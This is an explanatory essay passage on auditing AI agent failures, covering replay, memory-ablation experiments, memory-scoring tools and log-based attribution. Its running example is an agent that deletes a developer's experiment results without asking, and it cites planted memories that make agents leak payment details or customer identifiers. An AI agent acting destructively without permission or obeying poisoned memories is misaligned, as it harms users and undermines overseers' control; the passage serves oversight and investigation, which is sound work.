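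Zhao and colleagues made reproducible output faster by padding each batch to a fixed size with dummy requests, so that the chip can still use its faster methods. In one of their tests, a step that normally took 19.4 milliseconds took 88.4 with a fixed order of addition and 32.6 with padding. Reproducible output is therefore becoming more practical, but padding still made this step take about two-thirds longer.

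The guarantee also requires the same model, hardware and software. Someone investigating a session from last year may have none of these. Providers retire old models, and a successor may respond differently to the same note. Liang and colleagues' experiments suggest this, because they found large differences between Claude models. An operator can keep a copy of a model whose weights are public, but customers of a commercial model can't.

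Outside services also limit replay, because a recorder can save every web page an agent read but not the pages it might have read if it had acted differently. If the developer's agent asks for permission in a new run of session 21, the recording contains no answer. Similarly, an investigator using ReVirt can pause a replay and type new commands, but can't then return to the recording, because the rest of the log no longer matches the state of the machine.

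### What happened and what would have happened

People use "replay" for several procedures that answer different questions.

| Procedure | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Run the harness with the model's recorded replies | What the harness and the tools did at each step |
| Run the model again on the same prompt | How often the model gives the recorded reply |
| Run the model again with one memory removed | Whether that memory changes how often the agent acts in a certain way |

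Only the last procedure tests what caused an action. If an overseer deletes the note and replays session 21 with the recorded replies, the agent will still delete the experiment results, because those replies contain the original delete command.

Reproducible inference is of limited help in finding what caused an action. Removing a note changes the prompt and therefore every later calculation, so a run with the note and a run without it may differ by chance, even if each is repeatable. The overseer needs to compare many runs of each kind, using different seeds. Exact repetition is more useful for checking whether a log is genuine. If the model reproduces a long logged reply token for token, it is very unlikely that somebody invented the reply afterwards.

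### Removing one memory at a time

To test the note's effect, an overseer could use the same kind of isolated copy used in routine tests of a working agent. The copy would start from a snapshot taken just before session 21 and include a simulated developer who can answer questions. The overseer would run the clean-up request many times with the full memory and many times without the note, and count how often the agent deletes the results without asking. Replacing the note with a neutral one of the same length is safer than simply removing it, since a shorter prompt could itself change the agent's behaviour.

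Suppose the agent deletes the results in 20 per cent of runs with the note and 5 per cent without it. At most 5 of the 20 percentage points can be deletions that would have happened anyway, so the note was necessary for at least

1 − 0.05 / 0.20 = 75%

of the deletions that occur when it is present. The experiment can't establish whether the deletion in session 21 was one of them. It gives the overseer a probability for a past event, and that is often enough to choose a repair.

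The number of runs depends on the size of the difference. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 20 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the note has no effect, the overseer needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.05)² ≈ 73

runs per condition. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen 5 and 80 per cent.

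An agent with six weeks of notes may have 200 memories. Testing whether each one affected an action takes 73 runs with the full memory and another 73 with each memory removed, or about 14,700 runs in total. At 50 cents per run, investigating one action would cost about $7,300. With 200 tests, about ten memories with no effect would appear to have one by chance. A threshold strict enough to make even one such mistake unlikely would raise the total to about 38,000 runs.

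Testing memories one at a time can also miss the cause. Suppose the harness has copied the preference from the session 8 note into a general profile of the developer. If the overseer removes either text, the agent can still read the other, so the deletion rate may stay at 20 per cent, making both look harmless. To catch this, the overseer would have to remove memories in pairs. There are 19,900 pairs among 200 memories, and testing them all would take about 1.45 million more runs.

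Detecting a strong effect takes far fewer runs. A handful would show the rise of about 80 percentage points that Liang and colleagues found when Sonnet 4.6 had its own note. For Fable 5, whose rate rose only from 0.8 to 4.9 per cent, the same calculation gives about 255 runs per condition. So when something does go wrong, the models that react least to their notes are the hardest to investigate.

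Good records reduce the number of runs needed much more. If a lineage record shows that the harness loaded only four notes in session 21, testing them one at a time takes 365 runs in total, and testing all six pairs takes another 438. Without such a record, the overseer could remove half the memories at once, see whether the rate falls, and keep halving the group that contains the cause. One wrong answer would send the search into the wrong half, so each round needs more runs, perhaps 170, and eight rounds plus a baseline would take about 1,500. This search works only if a single memory is responsible.

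### Predicting a memory's effect

Some developers have tried to avoid most of these runs by training a model to predict their results. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores an agent's state just before an action and has a model rewrite one memory to remove any suspected harmful instruction while keeping the rest. It then runs the agent once with the original memory and once with the rewritten one, and records whether the agent's next action changed, whether an attack or rule violation disappeared, and whether a task that had failed now succeeded. It repeats this three times and takes the majority result.

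A small model then learns to predict these results from the information available before the action. It can score each memory while the agent works, without extra runs of the agent. DriftGuard adds about 1.5 seconds per task, including rewriting suspicious memories, while testing the memories directly takes roughly 20 times as long.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent booking a flight retrieves five memories. One that looks routine causes the agent to send payment details to an attacker, and the leak is prevented only when that memory is neutralised. Another memory looks suspicious but is harmless, so an overseer who judged the memories by their wording would probably have removed the wrong one.

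DriftGuard scores a harmful memory above a harmless one 77 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the test and the agent's model. That is better than any of the general-purpose models Pan and colleagues tried, but its flags are still unreliable. On the hardest of the three tests, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model, about 4 per cent of memories were harmful. DriftGuard found 55 per cent of them at a setting that wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless memories. In a batch of 1,000 such memories, it would flag about 23 harmful ones and 96 harmless ones, so roughly four in five flags would be wrong. An auditor could still use the scores to decide which memories to test first.

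The training method favours memories with strong effects. If a note raises the rate of violations from 5 to 20 per cent and the runs in each pair are independent, the violation will disappear in at least two of three pairs only about 9 per cent of the time. Pan and colleagues also changed one memory at a time, so DriftGuard's training didn't cover interactions between memories. The detection tests used memories that attackers had planted, so DriftGuard's accuracy on ordinary notes like the one from session 8 is unknown.

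### Finding the faulty step from the log

Other methods read only the log, without rerunning the agent. Their usual test is Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by groups of agents in which people marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. In 2025, the best of the first three methods tested on it identified the right step only 14.2 per cent of the time.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) raised this to 52.7 per cent. It uses a model to map which steps relied on the results of earlier ones, mark steps that may have gone wrong, and trace where each suspected error came from and what it affected. The model then chooses the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. In one case, an agent retrieved a ranking of films at step 12, another overlooked one of the films at step 16, and the final count at step 19 was too low. DeFA correctly chose step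 16. Accuracy fell to 40.2 per cent when the model made its final choice without the links between errors and their effects, so the links account for much of the improvement.

DeFA needs about nine model calls per log, a tiny fraction of what a full set of memory tests would take. But its accuracy fell to 17.2 per cent on logs of 33 to 130 steps, and an agent that works for days produces much longer ones. Failures in hand-crafted systems also remain difficult to attribute. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 55.2 per cent accuracy on Who&When's automatically generated systems but 29.3 per cent on its hand-crafted ones, which only equals the best earlier results.

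Scores are higher on a newer collection, Who&When Pro, where researchers inserted the errors. DeFA identified the right step in 80.3 per cent of 300 text logs, but the same model found it in 69.7 per cent when just asked to read the whole log. Single-agent logs are especially easy, and *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves them out of its test because methods already get nearly all of them right. Inserted errors are probably easier to spot than those an agent makes itself.

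A method can also name the right agent without finding the step responsible for the failure. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8 per cent of the hand-crafted cases but the right step in only 6.9 per cent. The position of the marked step can distort scores, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), because a method may do well by learning where such steps usually fall. That paper also cites studies that question whether a failure has a single responsible step. In the developer's case, someone could reasonably blame the installation in session 3, the wording of the note in session 8, or the decision not to ask in session 21.

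A method that uses only the log of session 21 can identify only a step in that session as the cause. However accurate it is within that session, it cannot trace the action to session 3 or session 8.

### When a bad memory looks like a faulty model

If the log leaves out the real cause, an investigator may blame whatever remains. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a company whose AI agents keep putting customers' identifiers in reports for the board. The company assumes the model is at fault and retrains it, but the problem returns because the agents are following a false policy document in their shared memory. The developer could make a similar mistake by switching to another model after losing the results, since the note would still be there for the new model to read.

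Ahad and colleagues applied the three original Who&When methods to 64 failures that they knew a corrupted memory had caused.

| Method | Blamed the memory | Blamed the model | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole log at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Repeatedly halving the log | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Reading step by step | 0 | 0 | 64 |

The paper's summary reports that the attribution system identified the model as the cause in all 64 cases, but only one method did so. The paper also compares these results with a 53.5 per cent success rate on ordinary failures, but that figure measures how often the responsible agent was correctly named, not whether the memory or the model was correctly identified as the cause. The table is still good evidence that these methods can't reliably recognise a corrupted memory.

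Ahad and colleagues also argue that the problem can't be solved from session logs alone, because a faulty model with a clean memory could have produced the same logs as a sound model with a corrupted one. Their argument holds only if the logs leave out what the agent read from memory. The agent cited the false document as its authority in 59 of the 65 cases where they examined its written reasoning. An investigator with a log of the reasoning and the retrieved documents would have known where to look.

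An agent's memory can also cause mistakes that look like poor ability. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memories had repeatedly linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a total. The agent then received a problem that mentioned Tuesday but asked for the total without doubling. It recognised that the correct answer was 61 and still answered 122. Someone who saw only the answer might conclude that the model was bad at arithmetic.

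Rerunning the agent can distinguish between these explanations. Ahad and colleagues removed memories one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often, and repeated the task until the harm stopped. This method identified the corrupted memory in 21 of 24 cases. It raised no false alarms in 14 harmless cases, but with so few cases the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 20 per cent. The method needed few runs per memory because the false documents had strong effects.

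In the three cases it missed, the model kept including patients' identifiers after the corrupted memory was gone, apparently because it had picked up the habit from other medical text accumulated in memory. Removing the false document was necessary in those cases but not enough. The memory and the model can also both be causes. If the note in session 8 led Sonnet 4.6 to delete the results but would have had no effect on Fable 5, the developer could prevent the next deletion by changing either the note or the model.
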